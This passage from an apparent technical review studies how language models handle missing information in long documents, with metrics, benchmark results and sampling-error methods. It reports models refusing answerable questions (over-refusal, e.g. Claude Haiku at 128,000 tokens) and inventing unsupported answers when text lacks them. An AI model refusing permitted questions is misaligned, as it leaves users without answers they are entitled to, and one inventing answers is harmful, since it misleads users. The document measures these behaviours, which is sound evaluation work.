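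A language model may also refuse after finding the answer, which can't happen under the search model. Claude 2.1 detected the sentence about National Needle Hunting Day but would not rely on it. Conversely, *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that reasoning models may recognise that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. Reinforcement learning made two models better at both detecting the missing information and refusing, but they still detected it more often than they refused.

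Both f and q will probably also change as a text grows. More biographies mean more distractors, which could raise f and lower R. A cautious model might also become more likely to refuse when the text is very long, which would raise both F and R.

In the search model, F = (1 − h)R, so F can't be higher than R. A model that seldom refuses when the answer is missing (low R) is therefore unlikely to refuse often when the answer is present (high F). This makes a low R evidence against blanket refusal, even in a study that tested only unanswerable questions. If R is high in such a study, we can't infer whether F is high or low.

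### Evidence that weaker models refuse too much

The most direct support comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took questions from three datasets, each with up to 6,000 tokens of text, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the text contained enough information to answer. Its judgements matched the researchers' own labels in 93% of 115 cases.

When the text was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well, while the smaller Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often refused or gave wrong answers. The search model predicts this mixture when h is low, because each missed answer becomes a refusal or an error. When the text was insufficient, the larger models often gave wrong answers instead of refusing.

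Joren and colleagues did not ask the same question with two versions of a text, so the questions with sufficient texts may have differed from the rest in other ways. The questions were also about real facts, which a model might know without the text. Leading models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient texts, so answering such a question was not always a mistake.

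*Prompt Design at Scale* gives more mixed support. One of its false-premise questions states that a star is 500 thousand kilometres wide and asks if that is right, when the text gives 412 thousand. A model that refuses has failed to use a fact in the text, so these refusals resemble false refusals. The table compares these refusals with a rough measure of ability, the share of replies in a separate test that followed all ten instructions.

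| Model | Refused at 2,000 tokens | Refused at 128,000 tokens | Followed all ten instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini Flash | 0.4% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 15.4% | 72.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 21.7% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.0% | 89.6% | 85.0% |

Every model refused more with the longer text. In both the Claude pair and the Qwen pair, the model that was worse at following instructions refused more. But both Qwen models were worse than Haiku at following instructions and refused far less, so how well a model follows instructions doesn't by itself predict how often it refuses.

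Refusals also rose as a text approached the model's context limit. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku was much closer to its limit of 200,000 than Sonnet 5 was to its limit of a million. Sonnet 5 refused much more often when the text reached 512,000 tokens. A fair comparison of two models might therefore test them at the same fraction of their context windows, as well as at the same number of tokens.

### Evidence that they do not

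In the *ClinTraceBench* results, by contrast, more text led to fewer refusals. The table gives each model's refusal rates on questions that the patient dialogues do not answer. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives accuracy on the benchmark's other eight tasks with the full record.

| Model | Refused, no text | Refused, last visit | Refused, full record | Other tasks, full record |
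|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 92.6% | 74.7% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.5% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 90.7% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 89.5% | 69.8% | 61% |

GPT-4o-mini was the weakest model on the other tasks and refused least with the full record, while Haiku was the second weakest and refused most. These figures don't support a simple link between weakness and refusal. Because none of the questions had an answer, the figures also can't show how often a model refused wrongly, and Haiku's 90.7% refusal rate may reflect careful checking or a habit of refusing.

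Part of the fall in refusals came from the grading, because the program that recognised refusals missed some wordy ones, such as a reply that no sodium value was reported on that date. With a more lenient program, the average difference between the last visit and the full record fell from 16.1 points to 9.2.

The full record was also short for a long-context test. The models used an average of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens per question with the full record, compared with about 1,000 with the last visit. The results show that extra text can make models refuse less often, but they are weak evidence of what happens at 128,000 tokens, where Haiku refused so often in *Prompt Design at Scale*.

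Tests with images also go against the idea that weak models refuse everything. In *MathDoc*, Zhou, Tuo and colleagues (2026) asked models to transcribe 3,609 questions from photographs of mathematics exams. Handwriting, creases or the edge of the photograph made 673 of them unreadable. The models were supposed to reject those, but most rarely did. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 15.3% of the unreadable multiple-choice questions, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, rejected only 50.7%.

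In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues erased increasing amounts of the text in 50 questions and recorded when each model began to reject at least half of them. Qwen3-VL-30B reached that point when 20% of the text was gone, while two models with eight billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL-8B, reached it only at 40%. The main results don't repeat this pattern. On real photographs, Qwen3-VL-30B rejected slightly fewer of the unreadable multiple-choice questions (14.2%) than Qwen3-VL-8B did.

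Models that answer questions about videos refuse even less often. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) deleted the right option from multiple-choice questions and added "None of the above". On the Video-MME benchmark, 11 models chose it between 7.9% and 40.9% of the time. When neither the options nor the prompt suggested that the right answer might be missing, each model pointed out its absence at most 2.4% of the time.

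The weaker model again refused less on a second benchmark, EgoSchema, where Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "None of the above" 27.5% of the time and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 60.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models chose "None of the above" when the right option was present. But a model that chooses it 8% of the time when it is correct is unlikely to choose it much more often when another option is correct.

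The formula F = (1 − h)R can reconcile much of this evidence. Poor search leads to many false refusals only if the model usually refuses when it finds nothing; otherwise, poor search leads to wrong answers. The video models and most of the exam-transcribing models seldom refused, so their weakness led to wrong answers. The claim that weaker models over-refuse is therefore more plausible for models whose prompts or training encourage refusal, as LongBioBench's prompt does.

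### Why missing text is hard to notice

Some researchers have looked for an explanation in how language models process text. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weight the parts of a text by relevance at each step. The model computes a query from the token it is processing and compares it with a key for each token it can draw on. Tokens whose keys match the query well have more influence on the result.

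When the text states P1's hobby, the keys for that sentence can match a query about it. When the evaluator deletes the sentence, those keys disappear too. Fu and colleagues suggest that models were so bad at listing missing lines in AbsenceBench because attention has no keys to match where a line is missing. In standard attention the weights must also add up to one, so other tokens receive the weight that the deleted sentence would have had, possibly including tokens in the sentence about another person's hobby.

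AbsenceBench uses poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, with about a tenth of the lines removed. Fu and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71.2% when it reasoned before answering, and Mixtral-8x7B did worst, with 14.7%. The code was hardest, and no model scored above 40.0% on it. An ordinary program could solve the benchmark by comparing the original and shortened documents line by line.

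Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, and asked three of the models to list the additions. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, so they could compare two documents well when the difference was added text. In the second, the placeholder experiment described earlier, a "missing line" marker in each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick gained at least as much.

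The marker experiment is weaker evidence for the attention explanation than it looks, because a marker does more than give the model something to attend to. It also shows where a line is missing, which would help any reader. Adding false markers where nothing was missing would make the markers less useful as clues. If the scores stayed high, the attention explanation would be more convincing.

Markers are no use as a remedy either, because anyone who knew where to put one would already know what was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes this point in a study of how models check clinical notes for errors. An automatic search for better prompts found a more practical method, which was to list what a note should contain and check for each item. A model could do the same in LongBioBench by listing the six facts in a normal biography and looking for each one in P1's.

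LongBioBench is also easier than AbsenceBench in one respect, because the question names the fact that may be missing. Low scores on AbsenceBench therefore don't show that a model would fail LongBioBench's "I don't know" task.

If the attention explanation is right, it accounts for invented answers better than for over-refusal. When a model doesn't detect that the answer is missing, nothing prompts it to refuse, so its R would be low. Something else must cause a model to refuse when the answer is in the context.

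### Search, instructions, training and distractors

Failed search can raise F even if the model's willingness to refuse stays the same. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in ONERULER the option of answering "none" apparently stopped models from reporting many numbers they could find.

Instructions can have a large effect even when search is easy. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions, with only some of the parts covered by the texts. One text stated that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare as the applicant, but it did not state what the surcharge pays for. A model could easily conclude, without support, that healthcare would be free once the surcharge was paid.

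With no instruction about missing information, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. When Mohammadi told the models to answer only from the text and to say when it did not cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, or 2% and 9% under a stricter model judge.

The instruction also raised Llama's refusal rate on answerable parts from 1% to 7%, while Haiku refused none of them. The search model fits Llama's figures well. If Llama fails to find about 7% of the answers, it should refuse 0.7% of the answerable parts when R is 10% and 7% when R is 94%. The instruction may simply have turned Llama's search failures into refusals, but with only 30 cases, this result is only suggestive.

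Training probably explains some of the differences between companies' models. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) added distractors to some of Chroma's needle tests. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*, Claude models often refused with distractors present, while GPT models tended to give plausible wrong answers. Both had the same needles to find, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference on its own.

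Further training can make a model refuse more without making it better at the task. When Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 3 with information about whether each text contained enough to answer the question, it sometimes refused more but gave fewer correct answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that video models refuse too little because they were trained on so many multiple-choice questions with a right answer. Zhou and colleagues similarly blame a lack of incomplete documents in training. Neither group tested its explanation by training a model differently.

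Distractors usually push models towards answering. In the video tests, most open-weight models chose "None of the above" less often on questions about time, where the wrong options were more similar to the deleted correct one. Wang and colleagues also separated the effect of extra content from that of extra length. When they gave Gemma 3 12B eight frames of each video and let it reply that no option was correct, it did so 24.5% of the time. Adding eight copies of the last frame hardly changed this rate (23.3%), but using 16 different frames lowered it to 18.4%.

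Not all invented answers come from distractors. *ClinTraceBench* examined replies based on the full record and found that slightly more than half of the real false answers gave a made-up value. The study concludes that models were mainly adding plausible details rather than confusing one visit with another. In Chroma's tests, distractors seem to have made Claude models more cautious, so the same distractors can lower R in one model and raise F in another.

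### An experiment to separate the causes

An evaluator could separate these causes by running the same LongBioBench pairs several times, each time making one change to both versions of the text.

| Suspected cause | Change | Result if the cause is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Failed search | Tell the model which numbered biography is P1's. | A rises and F falls, while R hardly changes. |
| Instruction | Remove the permission to say "not stated". | A rises, while F and R both fall. |
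| Distractors | Replace other people's hobbies with other facts of equal length. | R rises if the distractors were causing false answers. F falls if they were making the model cautious. |
| Training | Test copies of one model saved before and after a stage of training. | F and R both change, although the model finds as many answers as before. |

To test whether training explains the refusals, the evaluator needs to measure whether the model can find the answer, regardless of its willingness to give it. Whenever the model refuses on an intact context, the evaluator can ask again and require it to name a hobby. If it gives the correct answer, "dandyism", it could find the answer but had refused to give it. If it names another hobby, the search probably failed. A lucky guess is unlikely when there are many possible answers, but the new instruction might make the model search harder.

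Earlier experiments have covered parts of this design. Yang and colleagues ran distractor tests only on contexts that still contained the answer, and Wang and colleagues compared new and repeated frames only when the answer had been removed.

The evaluator should also repeat each change at several lengths, because a cause may have a larger effect in long texts, as the "none" option did in ONERULER. A test at 8,000 tokens might show little effect from the instruction, even though it causes many of the false refusals at 128,000.

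## Reading a reported score

A drop in joint accuracy can mean that a model finds fewer answers, invents more or refuses more. Four steps help to tell which:

1. Find A, R and F. If a paper reports only J, anyone with the saved replies can count the other three.
2. Compare A with R. J can't be higher than either, so the lower figure shows which half is holding the score down.
3. Compare R with F. A model that notices the deletion refuses much more often once the answer is gone.
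4. Compare the figures across text lengths, then across models at the same length.

The table gives the likeliest explanation for some patterns that can appear as the text gets longer.

| What changes | Effect on J | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A falls, F rises, R stays level | Usually falls | The model finds fewer answers and still says "not stated" when it finds nothing. |
| A falls, F stays level, R falls | Usually falls | It gives distractors as answers on both versions. |
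| A falls, F and R both rise | Either | It has become more reluctant to answer. J rises only if the new refusals fix more pairs than they break. |
| A stays level, R falls | Usually falls | It still finds the answers but invents more when they are gone. |
| A and R stay level | Falls | It increasingly refuses or answers the same questions whatever the text contains. |

An overall average can hide the difference between a model's performance with and without the supporting passage. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four models answered legal questions in twelve kinds of context and gave the ideal reply 69.7% of the time. The rate was 61.0% in the seven kinds that included the supporting passage and 81.9% in the five that lacked it, where the ideal reply was to refuse. These two figures still don't give F, because an ideal answer had to be correct, complete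 and fully supported, so the other 39% could be refusals, errors or incomplete answers.

### Plotting R against F

Plotting each model as a point, with F on the horizontal axis and R on the vertical, shows how selectively it refuses. A perfect model would be in the top left corner. A model on the diagonal refuses equally often whether or not the context contains the answer.

Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) drew such a graph in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*. They asked eight models to classify photographs of plants, pests and crop diseases. Each question listed up to four classes, followed by "None of the above" and "I don't know". They withheld the true class in 30% of the questions, so "None of the above" was correct.

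The wrong options also varied in plausibility. Plausible ones came from the same dataset, such as other diseases of the same crop, and implausible ones came from other datasets, such as diseases of a different crop. In the table, R and F count only "None of the above" replies.

| Model | R, plausible | F, plausible | R − F | R, implausible | F, implausible | R − F |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
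| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% | 15.4% | 30.1 | 62.3% | 28.0% | 34.3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 62.4% | 29.5% | 32.9 | 76.0% | 42.1% | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.3% | 18.2% | 24.1 | 57.1% | 25.5% | 31.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.2% | 32.5% | 19.7 | 66.5% | 49.4% | 17.1 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.7 | 49.6% | 25.3% | 24.3 | 41.3% | 25.7% | 15.6 |

Implausible options raised both R and F in seven of the eight models. Ranario and colleagues conclude that these models became more willing to reject the list but no better at telling when to reject it. A reader who looked only at R would think they had become better at noticing that the answer was missing. MiniCPM was the exception, because it often chose an implausible option instead of rejecting the list.

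In the table, R − F grew by 1.0 to 7.5 points in six models, but it can grow simply because a model refuses more, and it is always small for a model that rarely refuses. The measure d′ corrects for this by converting both rates to positions on a normal curve before subtracting. For Gemma-4-31B, d′ was 0.91 with plausible options and 0.90 with implausible ones. Across the seven models that refused more, d′ changed by −0.07 to +0.12, which supports the conclusion that discrimination hardly improved.

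The same study shows how much an average depends on the mix of questions. With implausible options, raising the share of questions missing the true class from 30% to 50% increased Ministral's accuracy by 7.7 points, and lowering the share to 10% reduced it by 7.2 points. Muse-Glimmer would rank first at 50% and fourth at 10%. R did not change significantly in any model, so these shifts came almost entirely from the weighting. A paired test fixes the share at half, but averages from benchmarks with different shares are not comparable.

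### Giving the model only the passage it needs

When F rises with length, removing the need to search helps to separate failed search from reluctance.

Xia (2026) set out a protocol for this in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. The model answers the same questions under four conditions: with no text, with the full text, with passages chosen by a search program, and with only the passages it needs. The score with no text shows how much the model can guess or remember. The score with only the needed passages shows what it can do when it doesn't have to search. The share of the possible benefit that survives in the full text is then

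(full text − no text) / (needed passages − no text)

On questions from HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 0.301 with no text, 0.689 with the full text and 0.795 with only the needed passages. The full text therefore raised its score by 0.388, which is 79% of the 0.494 gain from the needed passages alone. On synthetic texts of up to 16,000 tokens, where it could guess almost no answers without the text, the three scores were 0.008, 0.526 and 0.995, so the full text gave only 52% of the gain.

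Xia scored answers rather than refusals, but the comparison also works for F. In LongBioBench, the evaluator could give the model P1's biography alone, with the same instruction. Suppose F is 51% with the full text. If it drops to 3% with the biography alone, the model answers when it doesn't have to search, so the long text is causing the refusals. If it is still 45%, most of the refusals have another cause, such as the instruction. A long text might also make a model more cautious about answers it has found. Asking again and requiring an answer would help detect that.

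*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) uses a similar idea to define a "false abstention cost", which measures how often a model refuses questions it answers correctly from good passages when the passages or the instructions change. Questions the model could never answer therefore don't inflate the figure. For LongBioBench, this would be the share of hobbies the model reports correctly from one biography that it refuses to report from a thousand.

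In systems where a separate program finds passages before the language model replies, the evaluator can check directly whether the search succeeded. *The RAT* (2026) estimates separate refusal rates for failed, partial and successful searches on HotpotQA, and finds that refusals become less common as the search improves. Refusals after a successful search are the ones that suggest reluctance to answer.

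The evaluator should also check that the model received the whole text. In another experiment by Xia, Qwen3-14B kept 98% of the possible benefit at 4,000 tokens, 62% at 8,000, 30% at 16,000 and 15% at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, it kept all of the benefit when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text, half when it was in the tenth before that, and none when it was earlier.

Xia interprets this as poor use of evidence far from the end, but the figures are almost exactly what we would see if the software had passed only about the last 4,800 tokens to the model. This is only a suspicion, because Xia set the context window to 32,768 tokens. If the text was cut off, that would also explain much of the loss on the synthetic texts described above. In a paired test, cutting off the text would raise F and leave R high, just as failed search does, even though "not stated" would be correct for the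 text the model received.

### Whether refusals replace wrong answers

R and F both change when a prompt makes a model more cautious, even if the model is no better at choosing when to refuse. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that should stay about the same in that case. The measure is meant to capture knowledge-aware refusal, which means refusing the questions the model would get wrong and answering the ones it would get right.

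The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong. An index of 1 means that the more likely the model is to get a question wrong, the more likely it is to refuse it. An index of 0 means that the probability of refusal does not tend to rise or fall with the probability of error.

Measuring the index takes two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, and in the second it has to answer the ones it refused. Each question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model refused it and whether its answer was right. The probabilities for each question can't be calculated from the number of questions in each group, so Pan and colleagues assume that refusals and errors are determined by a pair of hidden scores with a joint normal distribution. They find the correlation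 between the scores that best fits the four counts and convert it to a rank correlation.

For example, suppose two models each refuse 20 of 100 questions, and each would get 20 wrong if it had to answer all 100. The first would have got 16 of its refused questions wrong, which gives an index of about 0.93. The second would have got only 4 of its refused questions wrong, the same error rate as on all 100 questions, so its index is 0.

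Pan and colleagues tested how stable the Refusal Index is by giving five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. On average, the standard deviation across prompts was 9% of the mean for the index, 39% for the refusal rate and 22% for an F-score that combines accuracy and refusals. But the index ranked models less consistently across datasets and prompts than the refusal rate did, until they removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate from both. They also warn that the index needs larger datasets than accuracy does.

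In a paired test, the index is most useful on the intact half, where it can show whether false refusals replaced wrong answers, which does little harm, or right ones. On the answer-removed half, every forced answer is wrong, so refusals can't be correlated with errors. Pan and colleagues had the same problem with unanswerable questions, so they mixed them with an equal number of ordinary ones. The average index for five models was 0.32 on that mixture and 0.48 on the ordinary questions alone. This suggests that models refuse less selectively when the context lacks the answer, but the mixing makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

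### How far to trust "not stated"

Someone who reads "not stated" wants to know how likely it is to be true. R does not answer this, because it starts from documents that lack the answer and asks how often the model says so. The chance that the reply is true also depends on F and on how many documents lack the answer. If that share is m, the chance is

mR / (mR + (1 − m)F)

Suppose a letting agent uses a model to look for pet clauses in 1,000 leases, and 100 of them have none. With an R of 85.5%, the model correctly says "not stated" for about 86 of those 100. If F is 4.3%, it also wrongly says "not stated" for about 39 of the 900 leases that have a clause, so 69% of its "not stated" replies are right. If F is 51.3%, it makes that mistake for about 462 leases, and 16% of its "not stated" replies are right.

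These values of R and F come from the search model in the previous section, where A was 95% with the short text and 40% with the long one. The table also shows the result for a paired test, in which half the texts lack the answer.

| | Short text (F = 4.3%) | Long text (F = 51.3%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Not stated" is right, half the texts lack the answer | 95% | 63% |
| "Not stated" is right, one in ten lacks it | 69% | 16% |
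| An answer is right, one in ten lacks it | 98% | 80% |

On the long texts, the agent should trust an answer much more than a "not stated". The paired test makes "not stated" look more reliable than it would be in the agent's files, because the answer is missing from a far larger share of the test's texts.

The ratio of R to F matters more here than R alone. If one document in ten lacks the answer, a model with an R of 40% and an F of 1% would miss most of those documents, but its "not stated" would be right 82% of the time.

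### Sampling error

A different set of fictional people would give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail score, which for J is √(J(1 − J)/n). Here n is 800 rather than 1,600, because each pair produces one pass or fail. With a J of 70%, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 67% to 73%.

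Yang and colleagues settled on 800 questions after finding that adding 32 more changed scores by less than one point. This is weak evidence of precision, because 32 more questions can hardly move an average of 800, even if that average is 3 points away from what a much larger test would give.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If several share one text, a model that handles it badly may fail them all. Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

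An evaluator comparing two models should check which pairs each one passed. Suppose model V passes 560 of 800 pairs and model W passes 584, a lead of 3 points for W. If we treat the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference is 4.4 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

But V and W faced the same questions, so the hard ones lowered both scores. Suppose they had the same result on 680 pairs, W alone passed 72, and V alone passed 48. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a formula for the standard error in this case. If b and c are the two counts of disagreements, it is

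√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

This makes the margin 2.7 points, so W's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models had disagreed on 300 pairs instead of 120, the margin would be 4.2 points and the same lead would be inconclusive. In that study, which compared models before and after training, the paired standard errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

McNemar's test, which is standard for such comparisons, uses only the disagreements. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the test statistic as (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement. For V and W the statistic is 4.4, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

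Many papers publish only the totals. For these, a rule of thumb comes from Wang (2025), who compared many thousands of pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of one model's score. If this also holds for joint accuracy, two models near 70% on the same 800 test pairs need to be about 3 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

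Comparing many models can also produce false positives. The 18 models in LongBioBench make 153 possible comparisons, and if all the models were equally good, about eight of those would still look significant at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that the data supported claims about their ranking only after pairing the results and correcting for the number of comparisons. Ranario and colleagues did both and found no significant differences among their top four models, which scored between 52.1% and 54.9% with implausible options.

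## Whether the results hold on realistic documents

In LongBioBench, the evaluator deletes one sentence, the rest of the text stays consistent, and "not stated" is the only right reply. Gaps in real documents are messier, and a plain refusal is often not the best response. The table adapts the six kinds of gap in *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) to made-up questions about a lease.

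| Kind of gap | Example | A helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The lease has no pet clause. | The lease does not state a rule on pets. |
| Ambiguity | The tenant asks about "the deposit", but there are two. | Give both, or ask which one the tenant means. |
| Contradiction | One clause sets a notice period of one month and another sets two. | Report both clauses. |
| False premise | The tenant asks when the garage will be free, but the flat has no garage. | Point out that there is no garage. |
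| Wrong level of detail | The tenant asks for the heating charge, but the lease gives only a total for all services. | Give the total and explain that it has no breakdown. |
| Opinion or prediction | The tenant asks whether the rent is fair. | Explain that the lease can't settle this. |

LongBioBench covers only the first row. A model could do well on it and still fail to notice that two clauses contradict each other.

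### Six kinds of gap in RefusalBench

Muhamed and colleagues started with questions and passages that answered them. They used 176 instructions to introduce flaws, such as making a passage give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Each flaw has low, medium or high strength. At low strength, a careful reader can still work out the answer, so the model should give it. At medium and high strength, the model should refuse and choose a code for the reason, such as "contradictory" or "missing".

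Language models wrote the altered versions and checked each other's work, and Muhamed and colleagues kept only the cases that every checker approved. This left 1,600 cases based on 100 questions with Wikipedia passages, and 1,506 based on 100 questions with several documents each. An expert reviewed 180 cases from each set and accepted 93.1% of the Wikipedia cases and 88.3% of the multi-document cases. Roughly one in nine multi-document cases may therefore be faulty, which would lower the highest score a model could reasonably get.

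The study tested more than 30 models, the newest from 2025. On the Wikipedia questions, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%. On the multi-document questions it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 47.4%.

These figures are stricter than R because a refusal counts only if the model also gives the right reason. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o failed to refuse 4.3% of the time, so its R is about 96%, but it chose the right reason only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. That rate probably overstates how often it would refuse answerable questions about an ordinary document, because the answerable questions here are the low-strength ones, which were altered to raise doubts. All the frontier models had answered the original Wikipedia questions correctly.

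Missing information was one of the easiest gaps for models to classify, while the wrong level of detail was nearly impossible to classify. This suggests that LongBioBench tests an easy kind of gap, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. When models misclassified another gap, they tended to choose "missing information", and a model that gave this reason for every refusal would never misclassify a case of missing information.

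Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither a larger model nor longer reasoning improves refusals, but their results on size are mixed. Refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% between the smallest and largest OLMo-2 models and tripled between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, but it stayed below 17% for Qwen 1.5 models of every size. The evidence on reasoning comes from one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which gained less than one point from up to 4,096 extra reasoning tokens.

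They also conclude that developers can train models to refuse selectively. Their main evidence compares a version of OLMo-2 that learned by imitating example replies with one that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The DPO version had higher refusal accuracy at every size, and 3.4 times as high at seven billion parameters. But at that size it answered fewer questions correctly, so it may partly have become more cautious. At the other sizes it improved on both measures, which is better evidence for their conclusion. The comparison doesn't test training aimed specifically at refusals.

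### Missing answers and misleading ones

Real documents often contain a plausible wrong answer close to where the right one should be. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite passages from ten question-answering datasets to create about 2,400 such cases. One question is whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or used public transport in 2009. The rewritten passage gives figures only for 2015, so a careless reader would still answer "carpooling".

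Ming and colleagues tested 18 models, released up to September 2024, on the original and rewritten passages, which were a few paragraphs long. For the rewritten passages, they told the models to reply "unknown" if the context had no answer. Every model scored lower on these than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly but refused only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones, so its joint accuracy can't be above 7.4%.

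Asking for an explanation as well as an answer improved the scores, to 71.8% for the best model. But the models had to answer first and explain afterwards, and the graders accepted any reply that mentioned "unknown" or, under a looser rule, a similar phrase. A model could therefore give an answer, admit in its explanation that the information was unknown, and be marked correct, which may account for some of the improvement.

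Setiawan compared missing answers with misleading ones by asking the same questions with different sets of five passages. The supportive set contained the right answer. The missing set covered related topics but contained no answer. The misleading set included one passage that supported a wrong answer. For a question about who sang a song, for example, Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer.

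The three models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters and dated from 2024 and early 2025. When allowed to refuse, they answered at most 1.0% of the questions in the missing set, but 41.6% on average in the misleading set. Rates in the misleading set ranged from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. When the models reasoned before answering, the average fell only to 37.8%, and they also refused more questions that they could have answered.

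Permitting the models to refuse also lowered the share of questions they answered in the supportive set from 91.7% to 79.3%. Just over half of the lost answers had been wrong, so the new refusals removed almost as many correct answers as errors.

Setiawan also tested refusing to answer whenever the model's answer conflicted with what it would say from memory. This check cut the share of questions answered in the misleading set to 13.3%, but the models then answered only 33.4% of the questions in the supportive set. It applied only when the model was fairly confident of its answer from memory, so it would give little protection with documents whose facts the model had never seen.

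Whether the answers in the misleading set were mistakes is debatable, because Setiawan had told the models to use only the passages, and one passage did contain an answer. Another task in FaithEval instead rewards models for following a false text. For example, the text claims that wood is magnetic, and the model is supposed to answer accordingly. An evaluator who uses real facts therefore has to decide whether the model should report what a document contains or judge whether it is true. LongBioBench avoids the problem because its people are fictional.

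### Long texts from the web

RefusalBench, FaithEval and Setiawan's test all use fairly short texts. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with longer ones. It has 254 questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. In the LongSeal version, the model receives one helpful document mixed with 12, 20 or 30 distracting ones, and the prompts average 27,600, 54,500 and 70,100 tokens respectively.

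LongSeal always includes the helpful document, so it can't measure whether models refuse when the answer is missing. It does show that a model can be much worse at finding answers in web pages than in biographies. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2 on LongBioBench's understanding tasks at 128K. On LongSeal, with the helpful document placed first, it answered 24.0% of the questions correctly with 12 distracting documents and 3.9% with 30. Its joint accuracy in a paired version with 30 distractors could therefore be no higher than 3.9%, even if it refused every time the answer was missing.

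Search is only part of the difficulty, since GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the questions correctly when it received the helpful evidence with no distractors. Many of the questions require calculation or several steps of reasoning, whereas a question about P1's hobby requires only finding a sentence.

An evaluator could add the missing half fairly easily by deleting the helpful document. This should leave most questions unanswerable from the text, because Pham and colleagues had already used GPT-4o-mini to filter out distracting documents from which a model might infer the answer. The evaluator would still have to remove questions that models can answer from memory, since GPT-4.1 got 15.0% right without searching.

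Only 11 of the SealQA questions have false premises. With web search, GPT-4.1 got one of them right and GPT-5 got six. Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after releasing the questions, so it may have seen them in training or found them online.

### Tests of assistant memory

Some of the longest realistic tests measure how well assistants remember earlier conversations. For *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions about simulated chats, with standard histories of about 115,000 and 1.5 million tokens. They made 30 of these by rewriting answerable questions to include a false premise, so the assistant should decline to answer. They did not score the original and changed questions as pairs.

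Only 6% of the questions call for a refusal, so an assistant that never refused could still score 94%. *MemStrata* (October 2026) reported 95% for a memory system that uses the language model Qwen 3.8 27B. A system could reach that score while correctly refusing only 5 of the 30 questions that call for a refusal. The same paper's 90.91% on LoCoMo covers only that benchmark's 1,540 answerable questions, so it doesn't measure whether the system refuses when the answer is missing.

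The grading may also be lenient. *HEAMS* (2026) reprints the prompt for the model that judges these replies. The judge has to decide whether a reply identifies the question as unanswerable, but the prompt doesn't cover replies that do so and then offer an answer anyway, so those replies could pass.

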